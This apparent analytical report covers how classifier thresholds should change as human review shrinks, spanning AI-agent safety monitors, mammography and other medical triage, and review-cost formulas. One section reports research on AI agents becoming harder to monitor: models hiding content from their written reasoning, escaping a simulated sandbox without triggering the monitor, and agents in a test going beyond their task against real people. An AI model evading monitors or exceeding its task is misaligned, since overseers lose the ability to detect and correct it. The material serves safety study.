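A classifier can also prompt the user when the user's intent is unclear. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trained a small model to label each action "execute", "ask" or "refuse". "Refuse" is meant for actions that are unacceptable whatever the user intended, and "ask" is meant for actions that would be fine if the user intended them.

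The model assigns a probability to each answer. If refusing is the most probable, it refuses. Otherwise, it compares only the other two and executes the action if

p(execute) / (p(execute) + p(ask)) ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold that the operator can change without retraining the model. The actions that lead to a question form a review band. Raising τ widens the band but never turns a refusal into anything else. Anthropic has since given auto mode a similar fixed limit, a category called "hard denies", which includes sending code or secrets outside the organisation. The classifier is not supposed to approve these even if the user asks.

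With τ at 0.68, the model asked about 5% of the actions it should have executed and executed 5% of those it should have asked about. Claude Opus 4.7, without special training, made these errors 14% and 15% of the time, respectively.

Chen and colleagues chose a τ of 0.68 because it gave the lowest sum of the two error rates. This is again Youden's index, which gives the two rates equal weight. Their test set contains roughly equal numbers of the three kinds of action, but in ordinary work nearly all actions are routine. If the monitor asked needless questions about 5% of routine actions, it would interrupt a run of 500 about 25 times, and people interrupted that often soon stop reading the questions. Real use would probably need a lower τ.

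By the same method, the best τ was 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database and 0.38 for a ticketing system. These differences must come from how the model scores actions on each service, because the sum of the two error rates includes no measure of harm. Chen and colleagues instead interpret them as showing that riskier services settle at more cautious thresholds. An operator who cares more about passwords than tickets would have to adjust the thresholds further. On an email system that was not in the model's training data, needless questions rose to 16%, which suggests that each new service needs its own threshold.

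The right answer also depends on the user. Chen and colleagues gave the model short profiles of cautious and permissive people, and tested it on actions where the profile changed the correct answer. The model's accuracy was 87%, while Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 72% without the profiles to 57% with them. Like the rules that Yang and colleagues added, a profile supplies knowledge that used to come from the person answering the prompt.

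This approach fails in an unattended run because nobody is there to answer. Every "ask" has to become either an "execute" or a "refuse", so a single threshold has to replace the review band. That threshold should depend on the harm from each kind of error rather than on τ, which reflects when a question is worth asking.

The better choice of classifier can depend on whether its output is enforced. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compared models that predict which permissions an agent needs for a task. RoBERTa-large, an older and smaller language model, granted fewer unnecessary permissions than Claude Haiku, but it withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, compared with 11% for Haiku. RoBERTa-large is the study's preferred choice if the system only observes, since a wrongly withheld permission then does no harm. If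 the system enforces its predictions, those 21% of tasks fail, and the study recommends Haiku where completing tasks matters most.

### Alerts after the fact

Many monitors flag sessions for staff or another model to examine afterwards, without blocking anything. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI developers now oversee the agents they use internally mainly with AI monitors, often built from their own models. The post focuses on whether staff would notice an agent that had subverted its monitor, and treats blocking as a separate matter.

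A late alert can prevent only part of the harm, so review achieves less and the best threshold rises. In the flag-review formula, M, the loss from a miss, shrinks to the part that staff can still prevent. In the worked example, the best threshold was 0.39 when review came before the action. It rises to 1.9 if staff can still prevent a fifth of the harm, and to 7.9 if they can prevent only a twentieth.

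Without human review, the system should use a threshold of 4.95. An organisation that turns alerts into automatic blocks should therefore raise the threshold if its staff usually responded in time to limit the damage, and lower it if they usually responded too late. The formula leaves out what staff learn from alerts that helps them with future cases, which is a reason to keep an alerting threshold somewhat lower.

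Anthropic reports that in May and June 2026 it had a model grade the harm in coding sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Most of the flags were false by this strict standard. That may be acceptable for a queue that a model reads, but it would not justify ending sessions automatically.

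Anthropic presents the gap between 6.3% and 2.4% as evidence that auto mode is safer. It may be, but users chose their own mode. The Gusto engineer, for example, returns to manual approval for production systems because mistakes there are serious. Users like him would raise the figure for manual sessions even if both modes caught the same share of dangerous actions.

In August 2026, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, disclosed that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest tests and, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its work.

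### Agents that are harder to monitor

A threshold also becomes unsuitable when the agents change. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make it possible to monitor agents were weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that some were weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

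One of those properties is that models write out their reasoning, which a monitor can read. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports the institute's figures. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only six-minute problems. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute did not measure how often they do this in ordinary use.

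OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that written reasoning will continue to become less useful to monitors as models become more capable. It found that better base models reason better without writing, and that later training can give models more control over what they write. OpenAI calls its measures of these abilities imperfect.

Auto mode does not depend on written reasoning, because its classifier never receives it. However, AISI also tested a monitor that checks only actions. AISI told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach. In the least protected version, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

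The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try; across all runs, the figure is about 16%. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. Attempts counted only if they succeeded, so part of the increase may reflect greater skill at escaping rather than poorer detection.

Suppose, though, that a monitor's miss rate did rise from 15% to 45% at an unchanged threshold. If scores follow the usual bell curves, those of harmful actions would have moved about 0.9 standard deviations closer to those of harmless ones. If the false positive rate had been 1%, changing the threshold to bring misses back to 15% would raise it to about 8%. In a run of 500 harmless actions, the monitor would then wrongly block about 39 instead of five.

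## Medical triage: clearing and recalling patients without a doctor

Radiologists who read screening images have the same difficulty as people who approve an agent's commands, which is that almost every case is harmless. More than 99% of screening mammograms come from women without cancer, and in many European programmes two people read each one. Software that scores the images could take over much of this work. The right threshold for the score depends on what a hospital uses it to decide.

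### Three uses for one score

A hospital can use the score to change the order in which radiologists read. Mirai, an open-source program that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer from her mammogram, has this role in a workflow that ICT&health's *AI triage tool reduces waiting times for breast cancer diagnosis* describes. It helps clinicians choose which women to assess first. A cancer with a low score still reaches a radiologist, but later. If reading a cancer sooner is worth D, and moving a healthy woman up the list costs d because others wait longer, the software should move a case up when

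p × D > (1 − p) × d

where p is the probability of cancer. The loss from never finding a cancer does not appear in this rule, so the threshold can be far too high for other purposes. Miglioretti and colleagues studied 3,468 screening exams, and AuntMinnie's *AI triage flags half of screen-detected cancers in top 2% of scans* gives the main result in its title. A clinic could read that 2% while the women wait. If it then stopped reading the other 98%, it would miss half of the cancers that screening now finds.

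US rules limit software that reorders the reading queue to that task. The regulation in the Federal Register (2020) allows it to run only alongside ordinary care, which every case still gets by default. The fuller text on FindLaw specifies that the software does not remove cases from the queue. The FDA's description of the product class limits the output of the image analysis to triage and notification.

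A second use of the software is to prompt an extra look at a case that readers have passed as normal. If it misses something, the patient is no worse off than she would have been without it, and a false flag takes a reviewer about a minute to check. Two of the earlier corrections apply to this threshold. One raises it because readers have already judged the case negative, and the other lowers it because another person will check the flag.

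The third use is rule-out, in which nobody reads the low-scoring exams. A cancer among them goes undetected until the next screening round or until the woman notices symptoms. The flag-review formula gives the threshold, since radiologists see only the exams above it. Regulators are strictest about this use. The NHS Breast Screening Programme requires two human readers (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026). ScreenPoint Medical makes Transpara, a widely studied mammography program. Its *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) states that Transpara's US clearance and European certificate cover the program only as an aid to a reading physician, so they do not cover rule-out.

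### An extra look in Aberdeen

The GEMINI study tested the second use on 10,889 women screened in the Aberdeen area in 2023 (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). Two people read each mammogram without seeing the software's output, and a third settled disagreements. If they decided not to recall a woman the software had flagged, two or three senior readers reviewed her mammogram with the suspicious areas outlined.

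The software flagged 1,345 women whom routine reading had not recalled. The senior readers recalled 55 of them, and 11 had cancer. The supplier had preset several thresholds, and the researchers also calculated what a stricter one would have produced.

| | Stricter threshold | Threshold in use |
|---|---|---|
| Women flagged for an extra look | 896 | 1,345 |
| Recalled after the extra look | 45 | 55 |
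| Cancers found | 10 | 11 |
| Precision of the recalls | 22% | 20% |
| Precision if every flag had led to a recall | 1.1% | 0.8% |

With the senior readers in place, recalls after an extra look found cancer about as often as routine recalls, which found it 21.9% of the time. Without the senior readers, the rate for the extra-look group would have fallen to about 0.8%, and the total number of women recalled would have risen from about 490 to more than 1,800, or 17% of everyone screened.

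The true precision of the flags may be somewhat higher than 0.8%, because the senior readers may have dismissed some cancers. De Vries and colleagues do not yet have the three years of follow-up that would reveal any. If the readers dismissed as many cancers as they found, precision would be 1.6%.

The difference between the columns shows that the lower threshold added 449 flags and found one more cancer. With reviewers, the extra flags led to nine unnecessary recalls and, judging from the recorded reading times, took about four hours of the panel's time. Without reviewers, they would have led to 448 unnecessary recalls. The panel confirmed only about 3% of the false flags. If it also recognised 90% of the cancers, which nobody knows yet, the flag-review formula implies that the threshold, expressed as a likelihood ratio, should rise by a factor of up to 27 once the panel is removed.

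Raising the threshold could not make up for all the information the panel had. In more than half of the cases the panel dismissed, the readers had compared the image with the woman's earlier mammograms and seen no notable change. The software could not use earlier images, so a harmless scar or lump that has looked suspicious for ten years will produce a false flag at every visit.

De Vries and colleagues assessed 17 workflows, most of them by simulation. In some, the software replaced the second reader when both its score and the first reader indicated that a woman was healthy. The study's main workflow combined this with the extra look. Its threshold for dropping the second reader was lower than its threshold for contradicting the human readers, so only exams with quite low scores lost a reading. The combination would have found 10.4% more cancers with slightly fewer recalls and up to 31%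 fewer readings. The reduction in readings falls to 19% if three people take part in every extra look instead of one.

At least one person read every mammogram in all 17 workflows. The simulations also assume that the first reader would work just as carefully knowing that there might be no second reader.

### Matching one reader or two

A hospital that replaces one of two readers with software has to decide whose performance the software should match. One option is to set the threshold so that the software alone finds as many cancers as one radiologist. Dembrower, Salim and colleagues tested this in *Implications for downstream workload based on calibrating an artificial intelligence detection algorithm* (2023). They used mammograms from Stockholm, with 1,684 exams of women with cancer and 5,024 of healthy women, weighted to give a realistic share of cancers.

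| | Sensitivity | Exams marked abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| First radiologist alone | 69.7% | 4.4% |
| Second radiologist alone | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Both radiologists | 78.6% | 6.1% |
| First radiologist and software matched to a single reader | 82.4% | 12.6% |
| First radiologist and software matched as a pair | 78.6% | 7.0% |

Software set to match a single radiologist doubled the number of abnormal exams to resolve when it replaced one of two radiologists. The two radiologists had often suspected the same women, since their separate rates add up to 9.0% but together they flagged only 6.1%. The software and a radiologist probably had fewer false alarms in common. When Dembrower and colleagues instead chose the threshold at which the software and a radiologist together found as many cancers as two radiologists, the extra work almost disappeared.

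This agrees with the full-review formula, which sets a higher threshold for software working beside a good reader than for software working alone. It also means that the threshold in the fifth row is safe only while the first radiologist stays, because it depends on someone else catching most of the cancers.

### Counting the cancers that clearing loses

Before using AI for rule-out, a hospital needs to know how many more cancers it would miss than it does now. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, offer a way to count them. They ran Mirai on 114,229 old mammograms from a hospital in San Francisco. Within a year of the exam, 864 of the women received a cancer diagnosis. Radiologists had recalled 716 of them at the time and missed 148.

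The framework uses three rates, each a share of the exams that the software clears. The gross miss rate counts every cancer among them. The net miss rate counts only the cancers that radiologists had caught, since they would have missed the others anyway. The adjusted rate also subtracts cancers that radiologists used to miss but might now catch, because they would have fewer exams to read and a larger share of those exams would contain cancer.

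| | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Exams cleared | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Cancers among them (gross) | 49 | 223 |
| Of these, caught by radiologists before (net) | 30 | 141 |
| Gross miss rate | 0.12% | 0.26% |
| Net miss rate | 0.07% | 0.17% |
| Previously missed cancers that radiologists would still see | 129 | 66 |
| Added misses if radiologists now catch 10% of those | 17 | 134 |
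| Added misses if they catch 30% | −9 | 121 |
| Unnecessary recalls avoided | 2,444 | 5,803 |

The 141 cancers are a fifth of all those that radiologists had found. The net miss rate is as low as 0.17% only because cancer is rare.

The threshold of 0.20 comes from Youden's index. At this base rate, the index weights a miss 131 times as heavily as a false positive, which here only means that a radiologist has to read a healthy woman's exam. Each reading takes about a minute, so the index counts a missed cancer as no worse than two hours of a radiologist's time and perhaps a dozen unnecessary recalls. Few hospitals would choose that tradeoff deliberately. Most existing software for cancer screening aims for a similar balance, with roughly equal rates of false positives and false negatives, according to *A Semiautonomous Deep Learning System to Reduce False Positives in Screening Mammography*.

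Bernstein and colleagues say that a threshold of 0.05 adds no missed cancers overall, but they assume that radiologists would catch 30% of the 129 cancers they had missed before, a figure the researchers call hypothetical. By the table's counts, radiologists would have to catch 23% to break even. If they catch fewer, clearing patients without a doctor misses more cancers than the old system did, and some patients may die as a result. Some of the 129 cancers may not have been visible on the original images, in which case radiologists could not find them however carefully they looked.

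At thresholds of 0.12 and above, the assumption no longer matters. Radiologists had caught more cancers in the cleared exams than they had missed in the remaining ones, so even perfect reading of the remaining exams could not make up the loss. Clearing only the lowest-scoring tenth of exams still loses two cancers.

The researchers prefer to aim for no additional missed cancers rather than weigh missed cancers against readings and recalls avoided, because they consider the relative values hard to define and justify. But a hospital still has to weigh them when it chooses a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.04 to 0.05 clears 7,561 more exams and misses 12 more cancers that radiologists had caught. A hospital that does so accepts one more missed cancer for every 630 readings and 43 unnecessary recalls it avoids.

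The counts also confirm that a reviewer's average performance is the wrong figure for the flag-review formula. Radiologists had caught 83% of all the cancers, but only 61% of those that scored 0.05 or less. Using the average would overstate how many cancers radiologists would have caught among the cleared patients, and so make the threshold too low.

Another approach sets the threshold directly from net misses. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviews 13 studies. In one, from 2019, researchers used the highest threshold that would have cleared none of the cancers radiologists had found in a validation set. On 26,540 new exams, the detection rate fell from 6.52 to 6.48 cancers per 1,000 exams, a difference of about one cancer. Other studies in the review based the threshold on workload, including one that fixed it in advance to clear about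 half of all exams.

### Recalling needs a far higher threshold

When software clears exams, no doctor reads the ones with low scores. A hospital could also recall women with high scores without a doctor's review, and the San Francisco data show how different the threshold for that would have to be.

Radiologists there recalled 9,892 women, with a precision of 7.2%. If the hospital recalled everyone whom Mirai scored above 0.20, it would recall 29,009 women with a precision of 2.2%. Mirai matches the radiologists' precision only at a threshold of about 0.55, where it finds 351 cancers, compared with the radiologists' 716. The comparison somewhat favours the radiologists, because a cancer in a woman they did not recall counts only if another doctor diagnosed it within a year. They also had three-dimensional images of some of the women, which Mirai could not use. Even so, the results show that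 a threshold suitable for clearing exams should not be used to recall people.

A German simulation in Sossavi and colleagues' review shows what can happen when nobody reviews the software's flags. It used the supplier's default threshold and counted a woman as recalled if either the software or a single radiologist found her exam suspicious. The recall rate was 25%, compared with 13% under ordinary double reading, and the cancer detection rate was 6.43 per 1,000 women under both. The 25% is an upper limit, because the simulation left out the meeting where radiologists normally discuss such cases and dismiss many of them.

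Two thresholds set far apart worked better in a Danish simulation of 114,421 exams. On Transpara's ten-point scale, the software cleared exams that scored below 5 and recalled women whose exams scored above 9.989, and two radiologists read everything in between. Recalls fell from 2.53% to 2.06% of women. Detection fell from 6.91 to 6.81 cancers per 1,000, or by about 11 cancers in all.

### A trial of unread mammograms

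The strongest test of clearing so far is AITIC, a trial in Córdoba, Spain, that Elías-Cabot and colleagues published in Nature Medicine in March 2026. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, it applied two strategies to the same 31,301 women. In one, two radiologists read every exam without software. In the other, the Transpara software sorted the exams into ten risk categories. Exams in categories 1 to 7 counted as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with its help.

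| | Standard double reading | Clearing plus assisted reading |
|---|---|---|
| Exams that radiologists read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers that only this strategy found | 24 | 54 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

Transpara's designers aimed to put about 10% of normal exams in each category, according to *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, which describes an earlier version. Seven categories should therefore hold about 70%. Bahl (2026), in *Breast Imaging in Focus*, gives the same 70% for the trial, but the software cleared 19,917 exams, or 63.6%. A threshold set as a percentage of one population will usually clear a different percentage of another. A hospital that had planned its staffing around 70% would have been about a fifth short of readers.

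The second strategy both cleared some exams and helped radiologists read the rest, so the increase in cancers found does not show that clearing was harmless. Clearing could only reduce the number found, so the gain must have come from the help. Of the 24 cancers that only standard reading found, 11 were in exams that the software had cleared. Radiologists read the exams containing the other 13 and did not recall the women. A third strategy, in which radiologists read every exam with the software's help, might have found more than 228 cancers, but the trial did not include it.

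In Bernstein's terms, the 11 are net misses, one for every 1,800 exams cleared. The gross number is unknown. Every woman was screened under both strategies, so researchers cannot attribute a later cancer to either strategy.

ScreenPoint Medical compares 11 cancers missed with its software to 54 missed without it. The like-for-like comparison is 24 to 54, which still favours the software. The company also reports that 91% of the cancers missed by the software strategy had been noticed by only one of the two standard readers, which suggests they were hard to see. In a programme with a single reader, clearing patients by software would probably have led to fewer additional missed cancers, since that reader would have missed many of these anyway.

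Some of the cancers that AI would clear are easy to see, and some are aggressive. In an earlier study, *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*, clearing the lowest-scoring 19% of exams would have missed no cancers and clearing 53% would have missed seven. A panel of radiologists judged six of those seven clearly visible. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software missed four triple-negative tumours, an aggressive type, and three of them had low scores. Double reading found all four. If such cancers are common among low-scoring exams, a miss there does more harm than the average miss, and the threshold should be lower.

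The trial's weak point was that recalls rose by 14.8%. Its criterion allowed an increase of no more than 5%, and recalls did not meet it, according to the abstract in the Institut national du cancer's *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026). But Bahl reports that recalls met the criterion, as does Allegretto in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The extra recalls came from the exams that people read, so changing the threshold for clearing patients would do little to reduce them.

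### One threshold, several kinds of image

Nine of the 11 cancers that the software cleared in Córdoba were in tomosynthesis exams. Tomosynthesis combines X-rays from several angles into thin slices through the breast, and fewer than half of the women had it. Based on the workload figures for each type, the software cleared about 9,150 tomosynthesis exams and 10,760 ordinary mammograms. That is one net miss per 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis exams and one per 5,400 cleared mammograms. The numbers of missed cancers are small, but if the risk were equal for both types of exam, a split this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time.

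One likely reason is that radiologists gain more from the slices than the software does. In a trial discussed in *Breast cancer screening with digital breast tomosynthesis*, radiologists found significantly more cancers with tomosynthesis than with ordinary mammograms. For software tested on the same population, the area under the ROC curve was only slightly higher, at 0.90 instead of 0.88. The study suggests that the software cannot yet use all the additional information, and that training images are scarce. If tomosynthesis helps radiologists catch more of the cancers that software scores low, clearing those exams without a radiologist misses more cancers that would otherwise have been found. Tomosynthesis then needs a lower threshold even if the software is equally accurate on both types of exam.

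An AI's performance also depends on the make of the mammography machine. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) applied another program, ProFound AI, to 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. The study first chose one threshold for all three of the programme's machines, then a separate threshold for each.

| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
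|---|---|---|---|
| Median score, out of 100 | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Sensitivity at a shared threshold of 23 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| False positive rate at a shared threshold of 23 | 23% | 22% | 5% |
| Best threshold for the machine | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Sensitivity at that threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |
| False positive rate at that threshold | 12% | 17% | 8% |

The program gave images from the Philips machine much lower scores, whether or not the women had cancer. With one threshold for all three machines, it would have cleared 12 of the 33 cancers that double reading had found on the Philips machine, and only 4 of the 82 on the other two. The overall sensitivity of 84% does not show this difference between machines.

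Separate thresholds recovered four of the 12. The program remained weaker on the Philips images, so changing thresholds could solve only part of the problem, and Blum and colleagues raise the possibility of not using AI on some machines. An executive of the company that makes the program said it was trained mostly on Siemens, GE and Hologic images. The separate thresholds are uncertain because the Philips group included only 35 cancers and the researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same women. They also used Youden's index to choose them, so the thresholds in the table show how much scores differ between machines but are not suitable for clearing exams.

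Newer equipment can have the opposite effect. In 2023, Kelly and colleagues ran Google's mammography software at two London screening services without sending its output to the clinic. With a threshold they had set on images from 2016, the software marked 11% and 12% of women for recall, while the first human reader marked 4% and 5%. The area under the ROC curve was still 0.98, so the software ranked the women as well as before, but the old threshold now lay at a different point on the curve. The researchers raised it after about two weeks. Nobody was harmed, but if the software had been recalling women by itself, hundreds would have received unnecessary letters.

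### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Clearing is further advanced for chest X-rays, which employers and immigration authorities require of many healthy people. In *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies of software that separates normal images from abnormal ones. The software cleared between 15% and 99.8% of the images. Its pooled sensitivity was 97.8% and its false positive rate was 5.2%, with a margin of error from 0.3% to 47% for the false positive rate.

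The three largest studies show that one summary figure can convey little. The last column, calculated from the review's counts, corresponds to Bernstein's gross miss rate.

| Study | X-rays | Share abnormal | Share cleared | Sensitivity | Cleared images that were abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow | 575,549 | 45% | 54.8% | 99.9% | 0.09% |
| United Arab Emirates, visa applicants | 1,309,443 | 1.5% | 71.5% | 96.2% | 0.08% |
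| India | 1,012,851 | 0.3% | 99.8% | 66.7% | 0.10% |

For all three systems, about one in 1,000 cleared images was actually abnormal. Yet the Indian system missed a third of all abnormal X-rays, while the Moscow system missed about one in 900. When abnormal images are very rare, software can clear nearly everything and still be right about almost every image it clears. A reliability target for cleared cases is therefore of little use without a sensitivity and a base rate.

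The Moscow figures also need caution because the review lists no false positives among more than 315,000 normal images. It also reports an abnormal share of 45%, although it cites other research that puts the share between 1% and 20%. Most likely, the count treated every image the software passed to a radiologist as truly abnormal. If so, the study measures the abnormalities the software missed when clearing images, but not how many healthy people it flagged.

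Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such systems are ready for clinical use and outperformed radiologists in direct comparisons, but both claims go beyond the evidence. They themselves rate its certainty as low, five of the 11 studies had a high risk of bias, and Vasilev also led the Moscow study, on which the review relies most. In one of the comparisons, the software had a sensitivity of 98% and the radiologists 48%, but the software flagged 62% of normal images and the radiologists 4%. Software with a low threshold will find more abnormalities than a radiologist with a high one, even if it is no better at telling normal images from abnormal ones.

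None of these figures is a net miss rate, because the review does not count how many of the cleared abnormalities a radiologist would have caught. As a safeguard, the review proposes having two programs from different makers check each image and clearing it only if both classify it as normal. Vasilev and colleagues expect this to eliminate all clinically significant errors, but that would require the two programs to never miss the same abnormality.

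American practice is more restrictive. Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage flags collapsed lungs and fluid around the lungs so that a radiologist can read those X-rays sooner. Its FDA filing, as Innolitics reproduces it, rules out removing cases from the queue or basing clinical decisions on the software's results alone.

### An eye test that acts alone

US regulators have gone further with diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system to give a screening decision without a clinician's interpretation (Epstein Becker Green, *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in FDA Permits Marketing of AI Software*). Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software returns either a referral to an eye care professional or an instruction to retest in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018).

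The trial behind the decision compared the software with expert readers. According to the University of Iowa (2018), the software detected 173 of 198 patients with more than mild disease (87%) and wrongly flagged 65 of 621 without it (10%). It returned no result for another 33 patients, so a clinic still needs a person for about 4% of cases.

Of the 581 patients the software cleared, 25 (4.3%) had the disease. That is more than 40 times the rate for chest X-rays, mainly because the disease was so common among the participants. If 5% of a clinic's patients had it, the same error rates would mean that 0.7% of cleared patients had the disease, and the share of referred patients who had it would fall from 73% to about 30%.

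AEYE-DS, a later device for the same disease, had to reach a sensitivity above 82% and a false positive rate below 13%, according to an Innolitics summary of its 2022 FDA filing. With two photographs of each eye, it achieved 93% and 8.6%. According to a second Innolitics summary of the filing, the device's performance on healthy patients fell slightly short of the goal with two photographs. Neither summary explains the difference.

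Those requirements would allow the device to miss up to 18% of patients with the disease. Mirai missed 5.7% of cancers at the stricter threshold in San Francisco, and Bernstein and colleagues still treated those misses as a loss that needed to be offset. The eye test can tolerate more missed cases because both of its errors do less harm. A false positive sends the patient to an eye specialist, who examines every flagged patient before any treatment. A patient the software wrongly clears is due for another test a year later, whereas women in the British breast screening programme wait three years.

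## Choosing a new threshold as human involvement shrinks

An organisation that cuts back on review has to work out how much harm its errors will do with fewer people checking, and then recalculate the threshold.

### From the action to the threshold

The first step in choosing a new threshold is to identify the action that a flag will now trigger. A flag that used to open a case file may now block a payment or delete a post. The consequence of not flagging a case also changes if someone used to look at it anyway. If one score triggers several actions, each action needs its own threshold.

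The next step is to re-estimate F and M for that action with nobody checking. Managers may find it easier to say how many wrongly blocked payments would be as bad as one successful fraud than to put a price on each. If the answer is 20, then M = 20 and F = 1, and the standalone threshold F/(F + M) is 4.8%. An answer of 10 would give 9.1%, and 40 would give 2.4%. A rough answer is good enough. In the worked example, where the true ratio is 20, setting the threshold for 10 or 40 raises the total cost from 1,197 to about 1,270 or 1,310, respectively. Keeping the flag-review threshold raises it to 3,114.

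The organisation also needs the base rate in the new setting. Under flag review, it knows only about the positives that its reviewers confirmed. In the worked example, a good reviewer confirms 84 of the 100 positives, so the base rate calculated from the records is 0.84% instead of 1%. If the reviewer confirmed only 13.6% of correct flags, the calculated rate would be 0.13%, and a likelihood-ratio threshold derived from it would be about eight times too high. To estimate the base rate accurately, the organisation has to check a random sample that includes unflagged cases.

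Then someone has to check that the scores are calibrated. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that cost-based cutoffs stop being optimal when the probabilities contain errors. If only the base rate has changed, the correction is simple:

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds)/(old prior odds)

Suppose a hospital takes software calibrated at a base rate of 5% and uses it where the base rate is 0.5%. A case that the software scores at 5% now has a 0.5% chance of being positive, and a 5% chance now corresponds to a score of about 36%. This correction assumes that the evidence is as strong as before, which was not true of the Philips mammograms in the Swiss study.

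Calibration is hardest to check at very low scores. Among 10,000 cases scored 0.1%, only about ten should be positive, so even a sample this large gives only a rough estimate.

If no reviewer remains, the new threshold is F/(F + M). If some reviewers remain, the organisation needs two thresholds.

### Two thresholds and the price of a review

Suppose that a review costs r and that the reviewer never makes a mistake. Clearing a case with probability p of being positive still carries an expected loss of p × M and acting on it (1 − p) × F, while referring it costs r. Referral is the cheapest choice when r is smaller than both of the other losses. The rule is therefore to

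- clear the case if p is below r/M,
- act on it if p is above 1 − r/F,
- refer it if p lies between the two.

With M = 20, F = 1 and r = 0.02, the review band runs from 0.1% to 98%. As r rises, the band narrows from both ends. It vanishes when r/M equals 1 − r/F, at r = MF/(M + F), or about 0.95 here. Both thresholds then equal F/(M + F), the standalone threshold of 4.8%.

The rule goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which studied when a pattern-recognition system should decline to decide. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) traces the idea to his 1957 paper. In the usual textbook form, both errors have a loss of 1 and a referral has a loss of c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the system refers every case with a probability between 20% and 80%.

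Losing reviewers has the same effect on the thresholds as a rise in r. If staff can review only some of the cases worth reviewing, each review displaces another, so its effective cost is the benefit the displaced review would have brought. The table applies this to the 10,000 cases of the worked example. The organisation raises the effective cost it uses to set the thresholds until the band contains only as many cases as the staff can handle. The last column counts each review at its actual cost of 0.02.

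| Price put on a review | Clear below | Act above | Cases reviewed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.1% | 98% | 5,660 | 144 |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 90% | 2,640 | 230 |
| 0.3 | 1.5% | 70% | 1,200 | 452 |
| 0.6 | 3% | 40% | 630 | 682 |
| 0.95 or more | 4.8% | 4.8% | 0 | 1,197 |

An organisation can therefore cut many reviews before the total cost rises much. Cutting reviews from 5,660 to 2,640 adds 86 to the total cost, while cutting the last 630 adds 515. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) proves that, in general, a limited number of reviews is best used on the cases with the largest expected saving, and that each further review saves less than the one before.

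The most valuable cases to review can differ from the most uncertain ones. Muric and Minton note that a system designed for accuracy should refer the cases whose probability of warranting action is closest to 50%, because accuracy counts both errors equally. When a miss is 20 times as bad as a wrongful action, the most valuable case to review is one with a 4.8% probability, where clearing and acting carry the same expected harm.

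Yu and colleagues tried such rules on a forecast of whether the Columbia River would be warmer than 18°C, which can harm salmon. They set the penalty at 100 for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review, so the two thresholds are 1% and 67%. With no reviewer, a threshold of 50% gave a penalty of about 2.6 a day, and a single threshold based on the penalties reduced this to 0.596. Adding a reviewer who made no mistakes and saw 31% of the days reduced it to 0.416. Most of the reduction came from moving the threshold, though the penalties are illustrative and the reviewer was simulated.

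### Reviewers who make mistakes

An imperfect reviewer narrows the band. Let h1 and h0 again be the shares of positives and negatives, respectively, that the reviewer confirms. The expected loss from referring a case is then r plus the expected loss from the reviewer's errors. The lower threshold is the flag-review threshold derived earlier.

The upper threshold is the point where acting at once becomes cheaper than referring:

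p/(1 − p) > ((1 − h0)·F − r)/((1 − h1)·M + r)

The table gives the band for each of four reviewers, with a review cost of 0.02. As before, the last row combines the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers with a stand-in figure for false flags. The last column shows the review cost at which the band disappears, (h1 − h0) × MF/(M + F).

| Reviewer (positives confirmed, negatives confirmed) | Clear below | Act above | Band vanishes at a review cost of |
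|---|---|---|---|
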